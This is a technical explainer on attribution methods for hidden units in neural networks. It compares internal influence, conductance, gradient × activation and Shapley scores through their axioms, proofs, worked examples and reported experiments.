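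Effects can also cancel within a single input, where absolute values don't help. A unit may affect the output directly and also through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +5 and the indirect effect is −4.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 2%, it gives −4.998, and the estimated total is 0.002, fifty times too small. To catch such units, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes one backward pass per layer.

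### The five axioms

Leino and colleagues justify the average derivative by proving that it is the only measure that satisfies five axioms. The first three concern an input $x_i$ to a function $f$, and the last two extend the measure to hidden units.

1. *Linear agreement*: in a linear model, the influence of an input is its coefficient. If $f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i x_i$, then $\chi_i(f,P)=\alpha_i$.

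2. *Distributional marginality*: if two functions have the same derivative with respect to $x_i$ at every input in the distribution, then $x_i$ has the same influence on both. If $\partial f_1/\partial x_i$ and $\partial f_2/\partial x_i$ are equal with probability 1 at an input drawn from $P$, then $\chi_i(f_1,P)=\chi_i(f_2,P)$.

3. *Distribution linearity*: the influence over a mixture of distributions is the weighted average of the influences over its parts. If $P=\int w(a)P_a\,da$, then $\chi_i(f,P)=\int w(a)\,\chi_i(f,P_a)\,da$.

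4. *Slice invariance*: the influence of unit $j$ does not depend on how a slice represents the rest of the network. Suppose that $s_1$ splits the network into $h_1$ and $g_1$, and that $s_2$ splits it into $h_2$ and $g_2$. The slices are equivalent for unit $j$ if its activation is the same in both for every input, $h_1(x)_j=h_2(x)_j$, and if setting it to any value $z_j$ has the same result in both:
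$$ g_1(h_1(x)_{-j},z_j)=g_2(h_2(x)_{-j},z_j)$$
where $-j$ means all the units except $j$. In that case, $\chi_j^{s_1}(f,P)=\chi_j^{s_2}(f,P)$.

5. *Preprocessing*: if a hidden unit perfectly reproduces an input, it has the same influence as that input. Suppose that $x_i=h_i(x_{-i})$ for every input in the distribution. Let $f'(x_{-i})=f(x_{-i},h_i(x_{-i}))$ be the network that calculates $x_i$ instead of receiving it, and let $s$ be the slice that exposes the calculated value. Then $\chi_i(f,P)=\chi_i^s(f',P)$.

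Slice invariance implies, for example, that the influence of $z_1$ should stay the same if someone records $z_2$ at twice its value and halves the weights that multiply it. The axiom does not require the same of $z_2$, whose influence halves even though the network computes the same output. A ReLU network allows such rescaling at any hidden unit, so part of a unit's rank may reflect its scale.

Images whose right half always mirrors the left illustrate the preprocessing axiom. A pixel on the right adds no information, so the network could copy it from the left instead of receiving it as input. The axiom requires the unit that makes the copy to have the same influence as the right pixel had as an input.

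### The two uniqueness proofs

The first theorem covers inputs and uses the first three axioms. Take a distribution that contains only one input, $a$, and let $c$ be the derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_i$ at $a$. Compare $f$ with the linear function $f'(x)=c\,x_i$. By linear agreement, $x_i$ has an influence of $c$ on $f'$. The two functions have the same derivative at $a$, so by distributional marginality $x_i$ also has an influence of $c$ on $f$. Any other distribution is a mixture of single inputs, so distribution linearity gives

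$$\chi_i(f,P)=\int_{\mathcal X}P(a)\left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_a da$$

To extend this to a hidden unit, we can turn the unit into an input. Imagine disconnecting unit $j$ from the layers below it and setting its activation with a dial, $u$. The quantity of interest now depends on both the photograph and the dial:

$$F(x,u)=g(h(x)_{-j},u)$$

If $u$ always equals $h_j(x)$, the activation that unit $j$ would have had, then the output is unchanged: $F(x,h_j(x))=f(x)$. Since $u$ is an input to $F$, the first theorem gives its influence as the average of $\partial F/\partial u$. At $u=h_j(x)$, this derivative equals $\partial g/\partial z_j$.

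Preprocessing gives the same influence to a hidden unit that calculates the dial's setting from the photograph. This unit belongs to a new slice, $s'$, which consists of the photograph and unit $j$. In $s'$ and the original slice $s$, unit $j$ has the same activation and the same effect on the output, so slice invariance gives it the same influence in both. Writing $\tilde P$ for the distribution of photographs with their matching dial settings, the whole argument is

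$$\chi_j^s(f,P)=\chi_j^{s'}(f,P)=\chi_u(F,\tilde P)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\big(h(x)\big)\right]$$

The three equalities use slice invariance, preprocessing and the first theorem, in that order.

Leino and colleagues mention only slice invariance and preprocessing in the second theorem, but those two axioms don't guarantee a unique measure. A measure that gives every input and every unit an influence of zero satisfies both. Uniqueness for hidden units depends on all five axioms.

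### What the axioms assume

Distributional marginality constrains the influence measure more than the other requirements do. Leino and colleagues present it as requiring that gradients outside the distribution not affect the measure. The formal version is stronger, because it also implies that only the derivative can affect the measure inside the distribution.

At $x=2$, the one-input network $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has the same derivative as a constant function, so the axioms require $x$ to have no influence there. Someone who thinks influence should reflect what happens when an input changes a lot or disappears has good reason to reject this axiom.

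Leino and colleagues say their framework satisfies sensitivity, which requires a feature to have some influence if two inputs differ only in that feature and lead to different predictions. Whether the framework meets this requirement depends on the distribution. In the one-input network, it fails when the distribution contains only the input $x=2$, but meets the requirement when the distribution covers the line from 0 to 2.

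The linear agreement axiom determines whether the measure keeps the sign of the derivative. If we change the axiom so that the influence of an input in a linear model is $|\alpha_i|$, the same proof shows that the only acceptable measure is the mean absolute derivative. If we use $\alpha_i^2$, it is the mean squared derivative. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the ordinary average to scores that prevent positive and negative derivatives from cancelling.

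The proof also requires the axioms to hold for a distribution with a single input. Someone might accept them for a broad collection of photographs but doubt that one photograph is enough to define influence. Without single-input distributions, the proof would need another assumption, for example that a small change in the derivatives causes only a small change in the influence.

Finally, the quantity must have a derivative. In the worked example, $g$ has none where $z_1+z_2$ is exactly 1, because the slope is 0 on one side and 1 on the other. This is usually a minor problem, since software picks one of the two values and few inputs land exactly on such a point. A yes-or-no quantity, such as whether the network chose "sports car", is a bigger problem because its derivative is 0 almost everywhere. A researcher has to use the underlying score instead.

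### Unrealistic inputs

Leino and colleagues rely on distributional marginality to avoid unrealistic images, such as the faded ones that integrated gradients uses. Their measure takes every derivative at a real input, but a derivative compares the output there with the output at neighbouring points, which may not be realistic either.

Suppose that two hidden units always have equal activations on real photographs, and compare three possible upper parts of a network:

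| Upper part | Output when $z_1=z_2=z$ | Influence of $z_1$ | Influence of $z_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1+z_2$ | $2z$ | 1 | 1 |
| $2z_1$ | $2z$ | 2 | 0 |
| $101z_1-99z_2$ | $2z$ | 101 | −99 |

All three give the same output on every real photograph, but the influences are completely different because they depend on what would happen if $z_1$ changed and $z_2$ did not, which never occurs in the data.

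The problem is general. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that, when data occupy only a small part of the input space, any classifier can be replaced by another that gives the same outputs on the data but has a gradient map close to almost any chosen target. Their theorem is about inputs, but the table shows that hidden units can have the same problem.

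According to *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022), gradients quickly become more aligned with the directions in which real images vary during training, then less aligned as the network fits its labels more closely. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to mislead the network, improved the alignment on all the tasks studied.

So the claim that internal influence uses only the network's behaviour on the distribution is partly true. Internal influence still has an advantage over integrated gradients, which both evaluates the network and takes derivatives at points far from any photograph. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the straight line from a baseline can cross regions where the model behaves erratically, or long stretches where the gradient is close to zero.

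*FRInGe* (2026) reviews several of the many other paths researchers have proposed. One gradually sharpens a blurred image, and another adapts to avoid unstable gradients. Manifold Integrated Gradients follows the data more closely, but it needs a second, generative model to learn where the data lie. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) needs no second model because it chooses the path using the explained network's own gradients, but it doesn't aim to stay near the data.

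A more realistic path doesn't solve the problem in the table. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ rise together from 0 to 1, every point on the path is realistic, but integrated gradients would still give the third network scores of 101 and −99, because it uses the same partial derivatives to divide the change between the units.

Whether this is a defect depends on the question. The second network in the table uses $z_1$ and ignores $z_2$, but this can't be learned from its outputs on real photographs. To find out which unit the network uses, we have to consider what happens when the two units don't vary together.

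### Quantitative input influence

*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) describes an earlier measure designed to separate the influence of correlated inputs. Its example is a hypothetical moving company that uses an automated system to choose whom to hire. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are correlated, so hiring rates alone can't show which one the system uses. The system approves 20% of women. Replacing each woman's recorded gender with a random value leaves this rate unchanged, but doing the same with lifting ability increases women's hiring by 20%, so the system is using lifting ability rather than gender.

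Quantitative input influence, or QII, is the difference that such a replacement makes to a quantity of interest $Q$:

$$\iota(i)=Q(X)-Q(X_{-i}U_i)$$

$X$ is a random input, and $X_{-i}U_i$ is the same input with feature $i$ replaced by $U_i$, a value drawn from that feature's overall distribution regardless of the person's other features. QII needs no derivatives, so it works with yes-or-no decisions, and the analyst only has to run the system, without seeing inside it. But QII, which preceded internal influence, relies heavily on unrealistic inputs, because replacing a feature independently can create cases such as an 18-year-old with a doctorate.

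QII can also measure the joint influence of several features. Suppose a classifier approves only people who are both old and rich. For someone young and poor, changing either feature alone makes no difference, but changing both does. Such cases are common in practice. Datta and colleagues trained a classifier on a dataset of personal attributes and examined its results for 19,537 people. For more than half of them, no single feature had any influence.

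Internal influence can also miss effects that appear only when units change together. On input B in the worked example, where $z_1=0.2$ and $z_2=0.3$, the derivatives of $g$ with respect to both units are 0. Raising either unit alone to 0.6 leaves $g$ at 0, but raising both to 0.6 increases it to 0.2.

Datta and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to divide a joint effect among features. The method changes the features one after another, records how much each change adds, and averages each feature's additions over every possible order. On input B, whichever unit changes second adds 0.2, so each unit gets an average of 0.1. The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies three conditions: features with identical effects get equal shares, the shares add up to the joint effect, and a feature that contributes more in one setting than in another gets a larger share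 in the first. Calculating it exactly usually takes too long, so Datta and colleagues estimate it from random orders.

Like QII, internal influence is defined for a chosen quantity and a chosen distribution, but it uses a derivative instead of random substitution. Before QII, *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (Datta, Datta and colleagues) used axioms to single out one influence measure for the features of a classified dataset.

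Sen's dissertation, *Influence-directed Explanations for Machine Learning* (2018), connects the work on inputs with the work on convolutional networks. Sen writes that it is difficult to explain how a system uses information because the system combines many inputs and can infer information that nobody gave it directly. A score for each input can't isolate inferred information, because no single input contains it. A hidden unit might contain it, so Sen examines both which factors were influential and what they mean.

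## Choosing a score: influence, conductance or gradient times activation

Internal influence depends on how sensitive the output is to a unit, but not on how active the unit is. Suppose a unit detects car roofs and the photograph shows a convertible with its roof down. The unit is inactive, so it adds nothing to the "sports car" score. Its influence on the difference between the "sports car" and "convertible" scores can still be high, because increasing its activation would raise the "sports car" score relative to the "convertible" score.

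*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) proposed conductance to measure how much a hidden unit contributes to the network's output. Conductance extends integrated gradients to hidden units.

### Four scores

For a photograph $x$ and a baseline $x'$, let $x(\alpha)=x'+\alpha(x-x')$ be the image a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the photograph. As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, the activation $z_j=h_j(x(\alpha))$ of unit $j$ moves from its baseline value to its value on the photograph. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four scores.

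| Score | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | $h_j(x)$ | how strongly the unit responds to the photograph |
| Gradient × activation | $h_j(x)\,\dfrac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\big(h(x)\big)$ | a linear estimate of what the output would lose if the activation fell to zero |
| Internal influence along the path | $\displaystyle\int_0^1\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\big(h(x(\alpha))\big)\,d\alpha$ | the average sensitivity between the baseline and the photograph |
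| Conductance | $\displaystyle\int_0^1\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\big(h(x(\alpha))\big)\,\frac{dz_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$ | the part of the change in output that passes through the unit |

The third score is internal influence with a distribution of interest spread evenly along the line from the baseline to the input. Leino and colleagues list that distribution as an option, but their experiments used real photographs, so the comparison doesn't cover every form of their measure.

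The differences are easiest to see when the upper part of the network is linear. Suppose a unit has a coefficient of 3, and its activation is 0.5 on the baseline and 2 on the photograph. Its influence is 3, its gradient × activation is 3 × 2 = 6, and its conductance is 3 × (2 − 0.5) = 4.5. If the unit were inactive on the baseline, its gradient × activation and conductance would be equal. In a real network, the gradient also changes between the baseline and the photograph, so the scores differ more.

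### Deriving conductance from integrated gradients

Integrated gradients gives each pixel a share of the change in output. To find out how much of that share passes through each hidden unit, Dhamdhere and colleagues apply the chain rule to the gradient inside the integral. If every route from the pixels to the output crosses the chosen layer, then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=\sum_j\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

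Putting this into the formula for integrated gradients splits the attribution of pixel $i$ into one term per unit:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=\sum_j \mathrm{Cond}_i^j(x),\qquad \mathrm{Cond}_i^j(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The total conductance of unit $j$ is the sum of its terms over all the pixels. Completeness follows from adding up the same terms in a different order:

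$$\sum_j\mathrm{Cond}^j(x)=\sum_j\sum_i\mathrm{Cond}_i^j(x)=\sum_i\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=f(x)-f(x')$$

The conductances of the units in a layer always add up to the change in output. The conductance of a whole feature map is the sum of the conductances at its positions.

The terms for single pixels also show which parts of the input a unit's contribution came from. In a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative, Dhamdhere and colleagues found three filters (feature maps applied to short runs of words) whose conductance on "this is not good" came largely from "not good". They then searched about 4,000 sentences for others with high conductance on those filters. Many contained a negation or a qualification, with some stray errors. They took this as a sign that the network has filters dedicated to negation, but reading a list of sentences gives only weak evidence for that.

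### A faster calculation

The original formula requires the derivative of every unit with respect to every pixel. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that their implementation did not scale well, and limited one of their tests to 100 images for that reason. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, removed the sum over pixels. On the straight path, $x_i-x'_i$ is the rate at which pixel $i$ changes as $\alpha$ rises, so the chain rule gives

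$$\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}=\sum_i\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}=\frac{dz_j}{d\alpha}$$

This turns the total conductance into the single integral in the table. It is also the formula for path integrated gradients, the general version of the method that allows curved paths, with the layer's activations in place of the pixels. With $n$ steps along the path and $x_k$ as the image at step $k$, a computer can approximate it as

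$$\mathrm{Cond}^j(x)\approx\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\big(h(x_k)\big)\,\big[h_j(x_k)-h_j(x_{k-1})\big]$$

At each step, the program runs the image through the network, backpropagates to the chosen layer and multiplies each unit's derivative by the change in its activation since the last step. Shrikumar and colleagues call this method neuron integrated gradients.

The activations must follow the path that the fading image produces, which is usually not a straight line. The version of the conductance paper that Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2019) published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, has an example. Take $z_1=x_1^2$, $z_2=x_2$ and $g=\sqrt{z_1}\,z_2$, so that the output is $x_1x_2$, and move from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. Integrated gradients gives each input ½. Since $z_1$ depends only on $x_1$ and $z_2$ only on $x_2$, each unit should also get ½, and with conductance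 it does. A straight line between the starting and final activations gives $z_1$ ⅓ and $z_2$ ⅔ instead. (The paper prints ⅔ for $z_1$, because it leaves a factor of ½ out of the derivative, but its argument only needs the value to differ from ½.)

Both divisions add up to 1, so both satisfy completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that every path with the same endpoints gives the same total, and that further assumptions are needed to determine the shares. The 2019 paper therefore also requires attributions to agree across layers in cases like this one. Conductance meets all four of the paper's axioms, but Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that proving it unique would take another axiom.

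Work on language models often uses simpler variants. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe two in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. IG-activations treats the hidden activations as if they were inputs and moves them in equal steps. IG-inputs averages the derivative along the input path, which gives internal influence along that path, and multiplies it by the total change in activation. The result is close to conductance if the activation changes at a steady rate. Arora and colleagues consider conductance arguably the most principled of the three, but recent benchmarks of gradient-based attribution omit it.

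### The dispute over sign

Dhamdhere and colleagues objected that influence can have the wrong sign. In their example, a network's only hidden unit computes $f(x)=-x$ and passes the result to $g(y)=y$. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The hidden unit's conductance is −1, which matches the change, but its influence is +1 for any input and path, because $g$ has a slope of 1 everywhere. They call this disagreement highly undesirable, since no other unit in the layer could be responsible for the fall.

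Both numbers are right, because they measure different things. Influence measures how the output would change if the unit's activation rose. Here it is +1, so raising the activation from −1 to −0.9 would raise the output by 0.1. Conductance measures how much the unit contributed to the change in output between the baseline and the input. The unit's activation fell by 1 between the two, which lowered the output, so its conductance is negative.

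The same can happen with a ReLU unit, whose activation is never negative. If the unit is active on a black image but inactive on the photograph, it can have a positive influence and a negative conductance.

Leino and colleagues replied that the objection assumes a measure should be complete. They saw no reason why a measure of sensitivity should be complete, and noted that even measures of credit aren't always. They cited power indices, which measure how much say each member of a voting body has. The mathematician Philip Straffin analysed two such indices, only one of which is complete, and showed that the right choice depends on how independent the voters are.

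For example, in a committee of three that decides by majority, a member's vote is decisive when the other two disagree. If all three vote by tossing separate coins, this happens half the time, so the three members' powers add up to 1.5. If instead each member votes yes with the same unknown probability $p$, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a member is decisive with probability $\int_0^1 2p(1-p)\,dp=\tfrac13$, and the powers add up to 1. Each index is correct for its own assumption about how members vote.

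The reply rebuts the objection that influence gives the wrong sign, but influence still doesn't measure contribution. A reader who treats a ranking by influence as a list of what produced the output can get both the order and the signs wrong. Leino and colleagues suspected that influence and attribution would each have their uses.

### Two faulty examples

Dhamdhere and colleagues also give two examples against gradient × activation, but neither works as printed. The first is about saturation, where an output stops responding to a unit that helped to produce it. The network computes $y=2x$ and then $z=\max(y,1)$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. They say that $z$ is stuck at 1 and that the gradient is 0. But $y$ is 2, so $\max(y,1)$ is 2 and the gradient is 1. The example should use $\min(y,1)$, which is the same function as the one-input network $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ and has a gradient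 of 0 at $y=2$.

The second example is meant to show that gradient × activation can overshoot. The network passes $x$ unchanged to $\max(y-1,0)$, and the input is $1-\epsilon$, just below the threshold. The gradient there is 0, not 1 as the paper states, so gradient × activation correctly gives 0. The overshoot occurs just above the threshold, at $1+\epsilon$, where the gradient is 1 and the score is $1+\epsilon$, although the output is only $\epsilon$.

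The ICLR version corrects neither mistake, and it explicitly states that the gradient in the second example is 1. The table shows that the criticism is valid once the examples are corrected. Each network has one hidden unit, so a complete score must equal the change in output.

| Network | Input moves from | Activation | Gradient × activation | Influence along the path | Conductance | Change in output |
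|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y=2x$, then $\min(y,1)$ | 0 to 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| $y=x$, then $\max(y-1,0)$ | 0 to 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $y=-x$, then $y$ | 0 to 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| $y=\max(1-x,0)$, then $y$ | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

In the last row, gradient × activation misses a unit that affected the output by switching off. Multiplying the gradient by the change in activation from the baseline would give the correct −1 there, but would not help in the first two rows.

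### Tests on Inception

In the preprint, Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the scores on nine hidden layers of Inception, an ImageNet classifier. These layers contain 5,484 filters. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters that a score ranked highest, removed them one at a time and recorded how far the logit of the predicted class dropped. They removed a filter by setting its bias to minus infinity, so its ReLU always returned zero. Then they calculated the Pearson correlation between the scores and the drops, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relation. They repeated the test on the review classifier, with 100 sentences.

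| Score | Correlation on Inception | Correlation on the review classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Conductance did not come first, but Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that the test favours gradient × activation. Removing a filter sets its activation to zero, and gradient × activation is a linear estimate of the effect of this, whereas conductance estimates the effect of changing the input from the black image to the actual one. Each Inception correlation also covers only the ten filters selected by that score for an image, so the scores were not compared on the same filters.

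The negative correlation for influence is an example of the sign problem in a real network. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute it to the word embeddings, whose mostly negative entries appear in the formula for conductance but not in the one for influence.

They also removed several filters together. Removing filters in order of conductance changed Inception's prediction after 3.7 filters on average. Only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten, and the most any image needed was 16. Removing the ten most influential filters changed only 5 of the 100 predictions. Influence did poorly as a guide to removal, but a filter with a steep slope can rank high on influence even when it has little activation to remove. Ranking filters from nine layers in a single list makes this problem worse, because activations can differ in scale between layers. The preprint doesn't report this count for gradient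 × activation, so the result doesn't show that removing filters by conductance changes predictions any sooner than removing them by that much simpler score.

Another test used the scores to choose filters for a new classifier. Dhamdhere and colleagues picked four sets of five ImageNet classes: one of dog breeds, one of water vessels and two chosen at random. They added up each filter's score over about 30 training images per class, kept the filters with the highest totals and trained a linear classifier on only those filters' activations. The table gives its accuracy on other images over all four sets, where guessing would score 20%.

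| Score used to choose the filters | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5% | 48.5% | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Gradient × activation | 56.9% | 76.0% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Internal influence | 48.5% | 62.2% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| Conductance | 68.9% | 81.6% | 86.0% | 87.8% |

Conductance leads most clearly with five filters, and gradient × activation is close behind by 20. Influence scored slightly higher than conductance in one comparison, 72.0% to 70.7% with 15 filters on the water vessels, but each set had only about 100 test images, so that gap is roughly one image.

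The ICLR version drops the removal experiments and adds a second test of this kind, on a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. With five filters, conductance reached 86.6%, influence 80.6%, gradient × activation 73.2% and activation 54.2%. With 20 filters, all four were between 91% and 94%. Influence scored higher than gradient × activation with five filters here but lower on images, so their ranking seems to depend on the network and the task. The test is also indirect, because a filter can help a new classifier tell classes apart even if the original network makes little use of it.

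Shrikumar and colleagues ran a removal test that suits conductance better, setting units in a handwritten-digit classifier back to their activations on a black image instead of to zero. They then checked how well the units' scores predicted the change in output. Conductance was no more accurate than multiplying the gradient by the change in activation. Its mean error was 457.9 in the first convolutional layer, compared with 457.3 for the simpler score, and 255.5 compared with 255.3 in the second. Conductance with ten steps also took 564 seconds, while the simpler score took about 14. They advise against generalising from this result, since the simpler score fails when units saturate.

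An older method, DeepLIFT, took about 15 seconds and had lower errors, of 422.2 and 145.7. It passes differences from the baseline backwards through the network by fixed rules. However, it can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. In an example from the ICLR paper, the output is $y_1y_2$ and DeepLIFT gives each unit a share of ½. If we replace $y_2$ with two units that each compute $\sqrt{y_2}$, the output stays the same, but DeepLIFT's share for $y_1$ falls to ⅓, while conductance still gives it ½.

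### Shapley scores for units

All the gradient scores can mislead when units are redundant. Suppose the output is $\min(z_1+z_2,1)$, and $z_1$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 while $z_2$ rises steadily from 0 to 3. Removing either unit alone leaves the final output at 1. Both gradients are 0 at the final activations, so gradient × activation is 0 for both units. Conductance is ¼ for $z_1$ and ¾ for $z_2$, because $z_2$ rises three times as fast as $z_1$ until the output reaches its limit.

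The Shapley value, which Datta and colleagues used to divide joint effects among input features, gives each unit ½. Either unit is enough on its own, so whichever comes first in an ordering gets all the credit, and each comes first half the time. For a network with $n$ units, the score of unit $i$ is

$$\gamma_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[V\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big)-V\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big]$$

where $R$ runs over all the orderings of the units, $S_i(R)$ is the set of units that come before $i$, and $V(S)$ is the network's output or accuracy with only the units in $S$ working. The scores add up to the difference between the full network and one with every unit removed, so they are complete too. They need no derivatives, which makes them suitable for quantities such as accuracy.

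In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) estimated these scores from random orderings. When they removed the 40 highest-scoring of the 200 hidden neurons in a digit classifier, accuracy fell to chance if training had penalised large weights, but only to 50% if it had not. This suggests that networks trained without the penalty spread their work over more neurons.

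They also scored the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B, a language model that sends each token through two of eight subnetworks, called experts, at every layer. The ranking picked out the experts that the model needed to solve school mathematics problems. Removing the 70 experts that had contributed least to arithmetic lowered its accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single top expert. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero.

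Computing time is the main obstacle. The Mixtral experiment used 1,000 orderings and took just under nine days on one high-end graphics processor. Scoring millions of neurons individually this way would be infeasible, whereas computing gradient scores for all of them takes only a few passes.

### Newer comparisons

Recent experiments confirm that activation alone is a poor guide. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, applied integrated gradients to the hidden units of the image classifier ResNet-50. They looked for groups of channels (their term for feature maps) that tend to contribute together, and for groups that tend to activate together. The groups based on contributions were a better guide to which channels to remove to stop the network recognising a class, and which to keep so that it recognised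 only that class.

They also found that channels in the early layers with large positive contributions at some positions tended to have large negative ones at others, though this pattern weakened in later layers. Where it occurs, adding up contributions over a whole feature map can hide most of what a channel does.

Researchers still use scores based on integrated gradients for single neurons, for example in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025). *NeurFlow* (2025), which scores the links between neurons in image classifiers, reports that integrated gradients gave correlations higher than those of most alternatives tested and about equal to those of Gradient SHAP, a related method.

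In language models, RelP has done better than IG-activations with less computation. RelP multiplies the change in a unit's activation by a gradient from a simplified copy of the model. The copy holds the attention weights and other non-linear factors fixed at their values on the current prompt, so RelP needs only one backward pass instead of ten. Arora and colleagues compared the two scores on the task of choosing between singular and plural verbs. They kept the highest-scoring units of Llama 3.1 8B and set the rest to their average activations. RelP was better in almost every setting, and about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the full model's preference almost perfectly. The comparison doesn't show how conductance itself would have done.

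The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of score. *FlyHack* (2026) checked two gradient scores for the connections in a model of a visual system against the effect of removing each connection individually, replacing its signal with zero, an average or its value on a contrasting input. The scores ranked the important connections highly whichever baseline they used, but their sizes were meaningful only for the replacement that matched the baseline. Conductance measured from a black image is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of setting the unit to zero.

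### Which score suits which question

| Question | Score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the unit respond to this input? | activation | the output may not depend on the unit |
| What would a slight increase in the unit do? | internal influence on real inputs | ignores how active the unit is |
| What would the output lose if the unit fell to zero? | gradient × activation, then actual removal of the top units | the estimate fails when the slope changes on the way to zero |
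| How much of the change from the baseline passed through the unit? | conductance | depends on the baseline and the path |
| What does the unit add when other units may be missing? | Shapley value | very expensive |

The right score for "why a sports car rather than a convertible?" depends on what the person wants to do with the answer. Someone who plans to steer the network towards "sports car" by adjusting units needs influence, including for units that are inactive on the photograph. Someone who wants to explain a decision the network has already made needs conductance or another attribution, applied to the difference between the two logits. Conductance divides the change in that difference, from the baseline to the photograph, among the units, so it only makes sense with a baseline that the person cares about. A black image is a weak baseline if the person wants to compare the car with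 the same car without its roof.

When there is no meaningful baseline, gradient × activation is a reasonable first pass, because it takes little compute and its errors are easy to catch by removing the few highest-scoring units. Reporting the gradient separately is also useful, because a high product can come from a small gradient and a large activation.

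## Finding out what the influential units represent

Every influence score only ranks the units, so the researcher still has to work out what those units detect.

### From a feature map to a picture

Leino and colleagues used their influence measure twice to find out what the influential units represent. They first ranked the units in VGG16's conv4_1 layer by their influence on the quantity of interest. Then they took each top unit as a new quantity of interest and measured how strongly every pixel influenced it, separately for red, green and blue. Finally, they scaled the pixels of the original photograph by these influences, so that the parts that drive the unit stand out.

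This produced the pictures of the wheel and side of the car for "sports car", and of the hard top for the question of why the network classified the image as "sports car" rather than "convertible".

The chain rule, which also splits integrated gradients into conductances, connects these pictures to an ordinary saliency map. For a single photograph, the gradient at a pixel is a sum over the units in the layer, and each term multiplies the unit's influence on the output by the pixel's influence on the unit. A gradient saliency map shows only the sum, while each of these pictures uses the pixels' influence on one unit, so the wheel and the side of the car appear separately.

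These are chosen pictures, and Leino and colleagues did not report how often the top unit marks a roof across the whole class, or whether people who hadn't seen the question would also call it a roof detector. A stricter test would be to edit the roof out of many photographs and check whether the unit's activation falls further than when an equally large piece of the bonnet is edited out.

Even a reliable picture shows where a unit's activation comes from, but not what the unit detects there. The roof area of a photograph contains a curved outline, dark glass, shiny paint and an edge against the background, and the unit might respond to any of them. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in a heat map for a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The map highlights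 the bird's black eye and red stripe but doesn't show whether their colour or shape mattered.

### Comparing images that excite the unit

Other images can narrow down what the unit represents. The simplest method is to run a large dataset through the network and display the images that activate the unit most. If they all show dark glass, and half of them contain no car, "roof" is probably the wrong name for the unit.

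A feature map has an activation at each position in an image, so a researcher also has to choose how to combine them when ranking images. Adding them up favours images in which the pattern appears many times. Taking the highest activation favours images with one strong example, which may be so small that a viewer can't tell what the unit responded to.

Real photographs can contain things that merely tend to appear alongside what a unit detects. The top images for a roof detector might all show red cars on racetracks, even though the unit responds to neither the colour nor the track. Optimising an image from noise to activate the unit avoids this problem, because the procedure adds only what raises the activation. But the resulting image may not resemble anything in the dataset, and a person still has to name what it shows.

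Both methods show what makes the unit most active. Achtibat and colleagues point out that these may not be the cases in which the network uses the unit, so they choose the example images by the unit's contribution to a prediction.

### Concept relevance propagation

Their method builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which Tan and colleagues used to explain wrong tokens. A unit's share of the output score is called its relevance. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, and input $i$ supplied $z_{ij}$ of its total input $z_j$, then input $i$ receives

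$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

For example, if a unit with a relevance of 8 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, the inputs get relevances of 6 and 2. Repeating this step down to the pixels gives a heat map for the whole prediction.

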